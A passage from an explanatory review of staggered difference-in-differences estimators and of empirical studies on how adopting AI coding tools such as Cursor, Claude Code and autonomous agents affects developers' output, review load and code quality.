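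Its parallel-trends assumption is also strong, because it covers every project in every period. If adopters and non-adopters were on different paths two years before adoption, those observations still influence the intercepts. Standard errors are also hard to estimate, because with one outcome per project and month, no calculation can fully separate an unusual effect from noise. Borusyak and colleagues handle this by assuming, for the standard errors only, that effects are equal within large groups, such as a cohort in a given month. If effects vary within these groups, the confidence intervals tend to be too wide.

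### The group-time estimator

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, instead estimate a separate effect for each cohort in each period. For the cohort that adopts in period g, the effect in period t is:

ATT(g, t) = E[change from g − 1 to t | adopted in g] − E[change from g − 1 to t | never adopted]

Each comparison starts from the last period before the cohort adopts. In the table above, the early adopter rises by 6 from month 1 to month 3 while the never-adopter rises by 3, so the effect is 3. The late adopter rises by 2 from month 2 to month 3 while the never-adopter rises by 1, so the effect is 1.

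Researchers can use projects that have not yet adopted an agent as controls, either alongside projects that never adopt one or when no such projects exist. The choice matters for coding agents because, by 2026, a developer who never uses AI may be unusual in other ways, while someone who starts three months later is probably more like the earlier adopters. But the pool of later adopters shrinks with every period, and any change they make in anticipation of the tool distorts the comparison.

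The method can also adjust for characteristics recorded before adoption, such as a project's age or programming language. It estimates the probability p that a project with those characteristics belongs to the adopting cohort rather than the never-adopters, then weights each control in proportion to p / (1 − p). A control with p = 0.6 gets a weight of 1.5, and one with p = 0.2 gets 0.25. Parallel trends then has to hold only among projects with the same characteristics. The adjustment fails if some kinds of project always adopt, because those projects have no controls.

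The group-time method uses a single starting period, so it relies less on the distant past than imputation does, but it is less precise. Borusyak and colleagues compared the two using data on American households' spending after the 2008 tax rebates. Confidence intervals were about 50% longer than imputation's for one version of the group-time method and 2 to 3.5 times longer for the other. Imputation is provably the most precise linear unbiased method when the noise is uncorrelated and equally large everywhere. Developers' output rarely meets that condition, but in simulations by Borusyak and colleagues, imputation generally remained more precise under more realistic noise.

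Relying on a single starting month also makes the method sensitive to the burst of activity around adoption. If the burst raises that month by 2 and then ends, a true effect of 5 is estimated as 3 in every later month. Imputation dilutes this error because it uses all the earlier months.

### Averaging across cohorts

With several cohorts, the group-time method produces many estimates, and the way researchers average them can change the conclusion. Callaway and Sant'Anna illustrate this with cohorts whose benefits fade but which differ in how much they gain. Here is an invented version with three equal-sized cohorts:

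| | First month of use | Second month | Third month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January adopters | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| February adopters | 5 | 4 | not yet observed |
| March adopters | 1 | not yet observed | not yet observed |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The effect falls over time in every cohort with more than one month of data, but the average rises because the cohorts with smaller gains drop out. A reader could wrongly conclude that developers get better with practice. Callaway and Sant'Anna's remedy is to keep the same cohorts throughout. With only the January and February adopters, the average effect is 7 in the first month and 6 in the second.

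The overall figure also depends on the weights. Averaging all six estimates counts the January adopters three times and gives 5.7, which describes a typical month of use. Averaging within each cohort first, then across cohorts, gives 4.5, which describes a typical adopter over the period studied. If keen developers adopt first and gain most, reporting only the larger number will make the tool look more useful to later adopters than it has been.

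### Event-study plots

An event-study plot shows the estimated effect, with a confidence interval, against time since adoption. Estimates after adoption show how the effect grows or fades. Estimates before adoption should be close to zero if outcomes for adopters and controls were moving in parallel and nobody reacted to the tool before adopting it.

Researchers traditionally make the plot by replacing τD in the two-way regression with a separate coefficient for each period relative to adoption, omitting the last period before adoption as the baseline. *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Abraham and Sun, 2018) showed that each coefficient can pick up effects from other periods when cohorts respond differently.

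This contamination can produce an apparent pre-trend where none exists. Suppose that, among the three projects with untreated outcomes of 0, the early adopter gains 6 in its first month and the late adopter gains 1. No project's output changes before adoption. The regression still gives a coefficient of +2 for the period two months before adoption, because it fits the same first-month effect to both adopters and adjusts the other coefficients to compensate. A researcher might therefore reject a valid comparison. Contamination can also cancel a real pre-trend and make an invalid comparison look valid. Random adoption dates would not remove the problem, according to *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (2021).

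Another problem arises when every project eventually adopts the tool. Suppose two projects adopt on different dates and both grow by one commit each month throughout. A common trend explains the data perfectly, but so does a tool effect that grows by one commit a month and starts before adoption because developers anticipate it. The regression cannot separate these explanations, and statistical software may drop an arbitrary period to produce estimates, which changes the slope of the whole plot of estimated effects. Borusyak and colleagues therefore recommend assuming no anticipation when estimating effects and testing that assumption separately.

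Even grouping periods together can give misleading estimates. In the tax-rebate data, households' extra spending faded quickly. A regression that assumed a constant effect within each four-week block estimated the extra spending over three months at $60.50 per household, whereas one with separate weekly coefficients estimated it at $26.80. Both estimates were imprecise, but Borusyak and colleagues traced the gap to the grouped regression's weights, which were large for the first weeks and negative for some later ones.

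### Testing for earlier trends

Borusyak and colleagues propose a test for diverging trends before adoption that uses only untreated observations, so the tool's effects cannot affect the result. The researcher refits the project and month intercepts on these observations, adding an indicator for each of the last k months before adoption. Earlier months serve as the baseline. If the indicators' coefficients are jointly different from zero, adopters had already begun to diverge from the controls. A larger k covers more months but reduces the test's power, because there are more coefficients to estimate.

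Plots from different estimators need to be read differently. Suppose that before adoption, adopters' monthly commits rise by one more each month than the controls' do. If a plot uses the last month before adoption as a fixed baseline, the estimates form a rising line. Some group-time plots instead compare each pre-adoption month with the month just before it, so the same divergence appears as a flat row of ones. A reader who expects a slope could mistake that row for a harmless difference in levels.

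Plots with many earlier periods also produce false alarms. With six independent 95% intervals and no real pre-trend, the chance that at least one excludes zero is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Callaway and Sant'Anna address this with wider bands that cover the entire path of effects with 95% probability.

Passing a test for parallel trends before adoption is only limited evidence that the assumption holds. Callaway and Sant'Anna call parallel trends "fundamentally untestable", and a small study may have too little data to detect even a divergence that began before adoption. Some researchers therefore calculate bounds on the effect that allow for limited violations of parallel trends, instead of relying on whether the study passes the test.

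Publishing results only when they pass a pre-trend test can distort the published estimates, because the random noise that affects the estimated effect may also affect whether the test is passed. The test by Borusyak and colleagues avoids this distortion if the noise is uncorrelated and has equal variance. Researchers studying coding agents cannot rely on this, because developers' output is often similar from one month to the next.

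### A simulation with known effects

The true effect is unknown in real data, so researchers can't use such data to check which estimator came closest to it. Alenezi (2026), in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, instead compared three estimators on simulated software teams. The simulation covered 5,000 teams for a year. About 30% of them never adopted AI, and the rest adopted it in week 16, 24 or 32. Alenezi also simulated each adopting team without AI, using the same random draws, so the difference between the two runs was the team's true effect.

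The outcomes were the share of deployments (releases of new code to users) that failed and the logarithm of how often teams deployed:

| | Failure rate, percentage points | Log deployment frequency |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 4.14 | 0.194 |
| Before-and-after comparison | 4.53 | 0.197 |
| Two-way fixed effects | 3.82 | 0.164 |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 4.33 | 0.194 |

In the simulation, two-way fixed effects underestimated the rise in failures by 8% and the rise in deployment frequency by 16%. Teams took about 12 weeks to reach nearly full use of AI, so early adopters' effects were still growing when they served as controls. The before-and-after comparison overstated the rise in failures by 9%, because defect rates were increasing for all teams. It overstated the rise in deployment frequency by only about 1.5%.

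The group-time estimator's confidence intervals included the true effect for both outcomes. Its interval for failures ran from 4.07 to 4.63 points. The interval from two-way fixed effects ran from 3.65 to 3.95 and did not include the true effect, and the group-time interval was nearly twice as wide. One of six intervals for the period before adoption excluded zero even though the true effect there was zero, which is a false alarm of the kind described above.

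These data are simulated, so they are not evidence about whether AI makes deployments fail more often. Alenezi chose the effects of AI, the speed of adoption and the common trend, and none of the AI parameters came from direct measurement. Different choices would change the size of the bias, and if the benefits faded quickly, two-way fixed effects could overstate the effect instead. The simulation also supplied exact adoption dates and error-free outcomes, which researchers who search public repositories do not have.

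Even under those conditions, some questions required large samples. Twelve teams were enough to detect the effect on deployment frequency at least 98% of the time. Alenezi needed 48 teams to detect the roughly four-point rise in failures 89% of the time, and 384 teams to detect, 91% of the time, a difference in that rise between teams with stronger and weaker engineering practices.

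## Staggered adoption in open-source projects

Public GitHub projects suit a staggered design because many have adopted coding agents on different dates and researchers can reconstruct their code month by month. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He and colleagues used such projects to study whether Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, sped up development and whether it made code harder to maintain.

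### Matching adopters with similar projects

He and colleagues searched GitHub in March 2025 for Cursor's configuration files. They kept the 806 projects with at least ten stars, which excludes most homework and toy projects. They dated adoption by the first commit that touched a configuration file. Most of these projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. The median project had three contributors.

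To find comparable controls, He and colleagues used propensity-score matching. A propensity score is the probability p that a project adopts, given its history. For each month of adoptions, they estimated it with a logistic regression, which in simplified form is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × age + c₁ × activity last month + … + c₆ × activity six months ago + d × all earlier activity

"Activity" includes counts of active users, stars, pull requests and issues. Because each of the last six months has its own coefficient, the model can give a growing project and a shrinking one different scores even if both had 20 pull requests last month. He et al. then matched each adopter with the three never-adopters that had the closest scores and the same main programming language. Adopters often shared controls, so the control group had only 1,380 projects.

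Projects with the same score have, on average, the same mix of the characteristics used to calculate it. Matching does not adjust for characteristics that the model leaves out, such as the developers' skill or their plans for the next few months. The models separated adopters from other projects well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.83 to 0.91, but this does not guarantee good matches, because fewer non-adopters resemble adopters when the two groups are easier to tell apart.

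Even after matching, adopters averaged 1,076 pull requests before adoption, while their controls averaged 266. This gap passed the usual balance check, which divides the difference in means by the standard deviation, because a few enormous projects make the standard deviation very large. For difference-in-differences, the imbalance matters only if the bigger projects would have changed at a different rate without adoption.

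### What changed after projects adopted Cursor

He and colleagues measured speed by commits and lines added each month. They measured quality by each project's total static-analysis warnings and total cognitive complexity, both from SonarQube. This program analyzes code without running it and warns of possible defects, security weaknesses and maintenance problems. Cognitive complexity is a score for how hard code is to follow. For example, an "if" inside a loop adds more to the score than the same "if" after the loop.

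Their main results come from the imputation estimator. They also ran the other two estimators on the same data ("n.s." means not statistically significant):

| | Imputation | Group-time | Two-way fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% (n.s.) | −0.7% (n.s.) | +17.8% |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +53.6% | +82.7% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | −10.5% (n.s.) | +18.5% |
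| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (n.s.) | −0.3% (n.s.) | +1.6% (n.s.) |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | −3.8% (n.s.) | +26.0% |

These are intent-to-treat effects of committing a configuration file. Parts of the paper's discussion give 25% for complexity, but its main results table gives 41.6%.

Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain in speed was gone after two months. The 28.6% gain is an average over all the months after adoption, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 58%. Warnings and complexity, however, stayed high.

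He and colleagues suggest that developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, ran into its limits and used it less. Their second analysis, which uses instruments, suggests that complexity also slows later work. *From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of declining use. It studied 1,240 projects whose developers had saved their chats with AI coding tools in the repository. Commits containing saved chats fell from 32.8% of all commits in the first month to 4.4% after a year, though some developers may have kept using AI and stopped saving the chats.

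Most of the extra warnings seem to concern style and maintainability. In a sample of warnings from the adopting projects, He and colleagues found that breaches of naming conventions rose by about 21 a month per project, while logic errors and security problems each rose by about two. They compared the projects before and after adoption, without controls.

### Why the estimators disagree about quality

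All three estimators show that adopters added more lines, but only two show that quality fell. The group-time estimates for warnings and complexity are slightly negative. He and colleagues note that many of their adoption cohorts have fewer than 100 projects, which makes group-time estimates noisy. Noise does not easily explain the whole gap, though, because the group-time confidence intervals end at about +14% for warnings and about +20% for complexity, both well below the imputation estimates.

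The paper's second explanation is that the two models adjust for different covariates. The imputation model adjusts for each project's current number of lines of code, contributors, stars and issues, while the group-time model adjusts only for their values before adoption. This difference could matter, but adjusting for current size should push the estimates the other way. If Cursor makes codebases grow, and bigger codebases have more warnings, the group-time model should find a larger rise in warnings because it ignores that growth.

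The two methods may also disagree because they use different baselines. Suppose a project's warnings climb from 100 to 140 in the months before adoption and then stay at 140, while the controls do not change. The group-time method compares 140 after adoption with 140 just before it and finds no effect. Imputation compares 140 with the average of the months before adoption, about 120, and finds a rise of 20. The imputation models passed their tests for trends before adoption, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

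He and colleagues prefer imputation because it pools all the untreated observations and passes those tests, but they advise caution about the quality results. The short-lived increase in lines added is therefore much better supported than the 30% increase in warnings and the 42% increase in complexity.

### What the robustness checks can exclude

If Cursor causes the changes, they should be larger where people use it more. He and colleagues repeated the analysis on projects where the developers who edited the Cursor files also wrote at least 80% of the commits. Some effects were stronger in these projects, and effects were also stronger where continued use of Cursor was more certain. This makes it less likely that the configuration files are a meaningless marker. But nobody assigned how much each project used Cursor, and a project where one or two people write nearly everything may also be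 a young project that is growing quickly for other reasons.

A second set of checks dropped months with no commits, and then months with fewer than ten. The results changed little, so they are not explained by adopters that stopped committing. But Cursor can affect which months have enough commits to be kept. Suppose an adopter makes 12 commits in a month with Cursor and would have made eight without it. That month stays in the data, while a control project's month with eight commits is dropped, so the remaining adopter and control months are no longer comparable.

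Nearly half of the adopters also showed traces of other AI tools, which could have influenced the results. The results were similar for projects with traces of Cursor alone, and when He and colleagues removed the months after June 2025, when Claude Code and Codex were spreading fast. Visible use of rival tools therefore does not explain the findings. These checks can't detect autocomplete or browser chats, which developers in both groups probably used. The study therefore estimates the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, which already included some AI.

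It also can't isolate the effect of Cursor's agent. Cursor could edit several files at once before it released its agent in November 2024. Projects that adopted before and after that date had broadly similar results, but many of the early adopters probably switched to the agent later.

### Autonomous agents and earlier use of AI editors

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied nearly the same design to agents that submit pull requests, such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. They started from the AIDev dataset, corrected some of its labels and searched pull requests up to November 2025. They dated each project's adoption from its first agent pull request and kept only projects with at least ten such pull requests.

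They then split the adopters by earlier use of AI. "Agent-first" projects had no trace of an AI code editor at any point. "Editor-first" projects had configuration files for Copilot, Cursor or Windsurf before their first agent pull request. Each group had its own controls with the same history of editor use.

| | Agent-first | Editor-first |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 401 | 117 |
| Controls | 606 | 73 |
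| Commits per month | +36.3% | +3.1% (n.s.) |
| Lines added per month | +76.6% | −6.3% (n.s.) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +17.7% | +19.0% (n.s.) |
| Cognitive complexity | +34.9% | +42.9% |

Projects gained speed mainly when an agent was their first visible AI tool. The differences in commits and lines added between these agent-first projects and editor-first projects, which already used AI editors, are too large to be sampling noise. Agarwal and colleagues interpret them as diminishing returns, since editor-first projects had already made the easy gains. But the median editor-first project also had 423 stars and 740 pull requests, against 68 and 122 for the median agent-first project. Large, established projects may need longer to review and merge an agent's submissions.

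Requiring adopters to have ten agent pull requests probably makes the speed gains look too large. A project that opened three agent pull requests and then became inactive is excluded from the sample, while a control project that became inactive is kept. Some of the 111% jump in agent-first projects' commits in the month of adoption also arises because adoption is dated by a pull request. However, their lines added stayed well above the estimated counterfactual for six months, a longer gain than Cursor adopters had.

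The quality estimates resemble those for Cursor, with complexity rising more than warnings. The evidence is weaker for editor-first projects. The confidence interval for the effect on their warnings runs from about −5% to +49%, and their complexity was already significantly elevated two months before the first agent pull request. The agent probably did not cause that early rise, since it had not yet submitted anything, but the AI editors already in use might have. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences "concerning" but do not consider them a sustained earlier trend.

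### Projects that give their agents written instructions

These averages may hide differences between teams. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) sorted the adopters in the same set of projects by the instructions for AI committed to each repository. Some had none, while others had files of rules and coding standards, definitions of specialised agents, or workflows that coordinate several agents. The main analysis compares 214 agent-first projects that had no such files with 182 that had at least one.

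| | No committed instructions | Some committed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Lines added per month | +48.1% | +68.7% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Cognitive complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |

Complexity rose about half as much in projects with instructions as in projects without them, even though the projects with instructions added more lines. A rule such as "never use magic numbers" (unexplained constants) could produce a benefit like this directly, because it applies to everything the agent writes.

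Each project chose whether to write instructions. Teams that wrote them may also review code more strictly, test more or use better models, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the instructions. They describe their results as a source of hypotheses, not as evidence of causation.

A bigger difficulty is that the study classified projects by the instruction files they had in November 2025, at the end of the data. Only 3.8% of the agent-first projects with instructions had committed them before the month in which they adopted an agent, so most of the files arrived during or after the period in which the code was supposed to benefit from them. The comparison understates the benefit if teams wrote instructions because their code was deteriorating, and overstates it if they wrote them once a project had settled down.

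Chance may also explain part of the gap. On the log scale used in the analysis, the two complexity estimates are 0.423 and 0.236, with standard errors of 0.118 and 0.077. If we treat them as independent, the difference is 0.187 with a standard error of 0.141, and the 95% interval, from −0.09 to 0.46, includes zero. The two groups share controls, which probably makes the true standard error somewhat smaller. The gap for warnings is even less certain, and projects without instructions already had raised estimates for warnings before they adopted an agent.

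Committing a short rules file takes little effort, so a team may reasonably do it on this evidence. The study does not show that the file would halve the growth in complexity.

### More code or worse code

Total warnings and total complexity normally rise as a project grows, whoever writes the code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) cites earlier research which found that technical debt (flaws and shortcuts that make later changes harder) in human-written software built up mainly when developers added new code. An agent could therefore raise both totals by helping people write more code of ordinary quality.

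He and colleagues include lines of code in their imputation model to allow for this. In principle, their 30% estimate is the rise in warnings beyond what an untreated project of the same size would have. The adjustment depends on how well the model learned the relationship between size and warnings from untreated projects. It also holds constant the size of the codebase, which Cursor itself changes. A control project that grew as fast without Cursor may be unusual, for instance because it had just gained several developers, so its warnings may be a poor guide to how many the adopter would have had. He and colleagues attribute much of the increase in warnings to growth in the codebase. They found that complexity still rose when they modelled the pace of development separately.

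On average, the editor-first projects did not add significantly more lines after adopting agents, yet their complexity rose by 42.9%. Extra code is therefore unlikely to explain the increase. The agents may not explain it either, given the early rise in complexity.

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, applied the same kind of design to larger structural flaws, such as packages that depend on each other in a circle. They compared 74 Java projects that had adopted agents with 77 matched controls. The adopters' codebases grew by 12.8% relative to the controls, while the number of structural flaws barely changed (+1.1%, with an interval from about −8% to +11%). Flaws per thousand lines fell by 6.7% because there was more code to divide by, so the drop is not evidence that agents improve the structure of software. Any rate per line can mislead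 in this way when AI changes the number of lines.

Larsen and Moghaddam also compare the 30% rise in warnings in the Cursor study with the 28.6% rise in lines added and infer that code became slightly worse per line. The two percentages can't show how many warnings there are per line, because the first describes a total and the second a monthly flow. In a project that has 50,000 lines and normally adds 1,000 a month, a 28.6% rise in lines added means 286 extra lines, which enlarges the codebase by only 0.6%.

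The study of structural flaws suggests that any damage from agents may occur only within individual packages. It covers only six months of established Java projects and measures something different from SonarQube's warnings, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

The choice of measure also matters for duplication. None of the three estimators showed a significant change in the share of duplicated lines after projects adopted Cursor. But SonarQube detects long runs of repeated code and can miss two functions that do the same job with different code. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents produce more of this kind of redundancy than human developers do.

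### Projects entering a building phase

A project may adopt an agent just as it starts a major new feature. Demirer and colleagues found the same timing problem with products that contain no AI. Neither matching on the previous six months nor testing for earlier trends can detect a plan that has not yet produced any code.

A burst of ordinary development would also produce the pattern in the Cursor study, a brief gain in speed and a lasting rise in warnings. Suppose a project has 10,000 lines, with one warning per 100 lines, and normally adds 500 lines a month. For two months it adds 3,000 lines a month, then returns to its usual pace. Six months after the burst began, it has 18,000 lines and 180 warnings. Without the burst, it would have had 13,000 lines and 130 warnings. The project has 38% more warnings four months after its speed returned to normal, even though the new code has the same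 rate of warnings as the old.

People often seem to adopt AI at such moments. Fang and colleagues could follow 608 projects on GitHub both before and after adoption. Activity in these projects was already rising before the first saved chat, and the trend turned down afterwards. In a raw before-and-after comparison, Khosravani and Mockus found that commits rose by a median of 5,483% among projects that had made six or fewer commits before they adopted OpenHands.

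Adjusting for lines of code should account for the ordinary warnings that come with a period of rapid development, but it works less well if new features attract more warnings per line than routine maintenance does. The speed estimates have no similar adjustment, so part of the gain in the first two months may reflect the timing of adoption. A stronger test would compare adopters with projects that started similar work in the same month without an agent, or use a change in access that developers did not choose.

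### Metrics designed for human readers

Even a real increase in complexity might matter less than it used to. Cognitive complexity estimates how hard code is for a person to understand. An agent that adds explicit checks for bad input will raise the score even when the checks are useful. A project that agents maintain also may not suffer much from code that people find tedious to read. He and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether such metrics suit AI-generated code.

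Fang and colleagues found no reliable increase in bug-fixing commits after adoption, and the average share of failed automated checks fell from 29.1% to 27.4%. Their study has no control group and identifies bug fixes by words in commit messages, so it could easily miss a modest deterioration. It also covers different projects, and nobody knows whether warnings or complexity rose in them.

There is also some evidence that code quality matters when agents work with code. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* reports that, in 465 agent-written pull requests, a code-health score predicted how many tokens (units of text a model processes) an agent used for review. The score differs from cognitive complexity, and token use doesn't measure the risk of a defect. But the result suggests that teams still have reason to consider maintainability measures when an agent will read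 the code.

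## Studies that follow individual developers

A project's output can rise because its developers work faster or because more developers join. Studies that follow individual developers avoid this ambiguity. They use a panel, which records the same people over many weeks or months, and give each person a separate intercept. This controls for lasting differences between people, such as their skill, their role or their team's preference for small changes.

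Timing can still bias these studies. A developer may use AI most before a deadline, install an agent when she starts a new project, or begin working evenings in the month she tries an agent. In each case, her output would have risen anyway.

### A company that ordered twice the output

He and colleagues studied the company whose chief technology officer ordered a doubling of merged pull requests. It sells a customer-support platform, employs several hundred engineers and does not cap their use of AI. Its records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The main analysis includes only the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. According to the company's telemetry, 451 of them used Cursor or Claude Code at some point and 113 never did.

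Output did roughly double. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month from January to April 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the order. New hires do not explain the increase, because the 246 developers who were active at both times went from 22.9 to 49.3. It is harder to tell how much of this came from AI. The paper gives four main estimates of how much a developer's output rose when she adopted it:

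| Model | Log points | Increase in pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with one company-wide step in June 2025 | +0.354 | 42% |
| Separate intercept for each month | +0.201 | 22% |
| Imputation | +0.132 (p < 0.10) | 14% |
| Group-time (Callaway and Sant'Anna) | +0.162 (n.s.) | 18% |

The baseline model allows for only one company-wide change, at the date of the order. But output kept rising across the company for months afterwards, while more developers started using AI, so the baseline estimate of AI's effect includes much of this shared rise. Giving each month its own intercept removes the shared rise and lowers the estimate by over 40%.

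The last two methods also exclude earlier adopters from the controls. He and colleagues argue that both methods' estimates are too low. Output rose steeply in early 2026 among developers with and without AI, and both methods treat that rise as a general time trend. They argue that this understates an effect that grows as people use AI more.

However, a growing effect does not easily explain this pattern. If earlier adopters' output was still climbing, dropping them as controls should have raised the estimate, but the estimate fell. The gain also shows little sign of growing over time. The imputation estimate is 14% one month after adoption, 22% after three months, 16% after six and 21% after nine.

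A more important question is why developers without AI also produced more in early 2026. If they were responding to the target, it is correct to subtract the rise. If they were using AI that the telemetry missed, subtracting the rise removes part of AI's own effect. The telemetry did miss some use, since 36 of the 113 supposed never-adopters had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-authored. If those 36 gained as much as the recorded adopters, the imputation estimate should be about 0.132 / (1 − 36/113) = 0.19, close to the estimate with month intercepts. This correction is rough, because one labelled pull request does not show regular use and another 87 developers had one before their recorded start.

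When He and colleagues counted labelled pull requests as AI use, the baseline estimate rose from 0.354 to 0.410. This is weaker support than it seems, because the check counts someone as a user in any month with a labelled pull request, and a month with 40 pull requests is more likely to contain one than a month with four. The paper reports this check only for the baseline model.

Chance could also explain the gap between the lower three estimates. In March and April 2026, only 36 developers had any month without recorded AI use, so there were few controls. The p-value for imputation implies a 95% interval that runs from about zero to an upper limit between 0.26 and 0.29. This interval includes the 0.201 from the model with month intercepts but not the baseline's 0.354. A gain of roughly 15% to 20% is consistent with all three stricter models.

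The paper's headline figure of 46% is higher because it adds a gain from accumulated use:

log(pull requests) = developer intercept + month intercept + 0.11 × uses AI + 0.025 × log(1 + AI-written lines so far) + error

By April 2026, the accumulated-use term added about 0.27 for the average user, bringing the total to 0.38, or 46%. But AI-written lines accumulate fastest for developers whose work is going well. Counting only the lines up to the previous month prevents feedback within a month, but not across several productive months. He and colleagues therefore treat the slope as an association. They suggest that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09, depending on how much of the shared increase came from AI. The lower figure relies on that slope and would be nearer 1.15 with imputation.

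### How the company met its target

Engineers who have to double their pull requests can do it by splitting each change in two. He et al. found little sign of such splitting. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The evidence is less clear in the stricter model, which includes month intercepts. Pull requests rose by about 15% at adoption in a Poisson regression, while lines changed rose by a statistically insignificant 6%. Pull requests may also be longer only because their code is wordier.

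At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers opened 2.1 times as many feature pull requests and 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before adoption, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, so the extra work was not mostly routine. The researchers classified pull requests by title and branch name, and a third did not fit any category. AI tools also write more regular titles than people do, which may exaggerate the growth in the recognised categories.

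Developers also worked on more days, 15.2 a month instead of 14.1, and did 11% of their work outside their usual hours instead of 7%. The extra days explain at most a fifth of the total gain by April 2026, but with month intercepts they explain about half of the initial jump at adoption. Some of the extra days may be a result of AI, since every additional pull request leaves a timestamp. Others may come from people who decided to work harder in the month they adopted AI, which a comparison with their own past can't rule out.

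Reviewers bore much of the burden. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. This extra load can also slow colleagues in the comparison group, which is a form of interference. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of the same size by the same author in the same month.

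The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo earlier ones, stayed flat. Developers were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-authored pull request, but they were also about five points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. They are weaker evidence against slower damage, because somebody has to notice a defect before reverting the change that caused it, and people were reading less of the code.

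The company's experience may not apply to other companies. The baseline gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. Spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, which increased the cost per pull request more than tenfold.

### Controls from a year earlier

Nearly everyone at that company had adopted AI by 2026, which left few developers to serve as controls. Demirer and colleagues instead take their controls from the past. They match each adopter with a developer who never adopts the tool, opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier, and had made a similar number of commits in the weeks before. Someone who started using Codex in June 2025 might have a control from June 2024. Matching on date and recent commits ensures that both developers are active when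 the comparison begins.

Each person's weekly output is then divided by her own earlier average. Suppose the adopter goes from 5 commits a week to 11, a ratio of 2.2, while the control, observed a year earlier, goes from 5 to 5.5, a ratio of 1.1. The estimated effect is 2.2 − 1.1 = 1.1, or 110% of the adopter's earlier output.

Comparing adopters with matched developers from the previous year limits two problems with using current non-adopters: they may use AI undetected, and those who really avoid it may be less active in other ways. The design assumes that without the new tool, adopters' output in 2025 would have changed by the same proportion over those weeks as their matches' output did in 2024. Seasonal changes and any constant difference in activity between the years cancel out, but the effect of a wave of new projects in late 2025 would not. If such a wave would have raised adopters'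 output by 20% even without agents, the estimate is 20 percentage points too high.

The meaning of "without AI" also depends on the year. The controls for autocomplete come from 2021, when hardly anyone had such tools, while those for agents come from 2024, when many developers already used autocomplete and chatbots. The agent estimates are therefore relative to ordinary practice in 2024, and they include any benefit from improvements in other AI tools since then.

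Opening a pull request may still be a weaker sign of a busy spell ahead than installing a new tool. Demirer and colleagues found a lasting 23% effect for Docker, which they treat as an upper bound on the bias from busy spells. This is far below the 109% effect they found for supervised agents. The 23% may overstate the bias, because some people who adopted Docker in 2025 may have started using agents too. But the bound fails if people who adopt agents have bigger plans than people who adopt Docker, for instance if they have just decided to build a product.

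The choice of controls also affects what researchers conclude about better models. Demirer and colleagues found that, among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released the model Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They attribute the rise mainly to the model rather than to practice. At the company with the doubling target, AI users gained no more than non-users after the same release. The two findings are compatible because the first study used controls from 2024, so its estimate includes the effects of everything new about late 2025. The second used month intercepts, which remove any change that users shared with their colleagues.

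### From code to releases

Demirer and colleagues estimated effects at each stage from writing code to releasing software. These are the results 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
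| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | +30% |

The paper reports cumulative effects on commits of about 40% for autocomplete, 140% when supervised agents are added and 180% when autonomous agents are added too. The corresponding totals are 50% for projects and 30% for releases. These totals are sums of separate estimates for different people. Developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 made about 18 commits a week beforehand, while those who adopted agents in 2025 made about six. Adding the percentages also assumes that they share a baseline. If agents multiplied output that autocomplete had already raised, the combined effect on commits would be about 230%. The sums therefore indicate the rough size of the effects but don't describe what happened to any particular group.

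The figures for autonomous agents include only the agents' own output, as a percentage of what the developer produced before. The estimate for supervised agents includes changes in the developer's own commits. If an autonomous agent gives her time to write more code herself, the extra code therefore raises the estimate for supervised agents.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effects with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing and testing. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor of A and human effort stays fixed, the next stage grows by:

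[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

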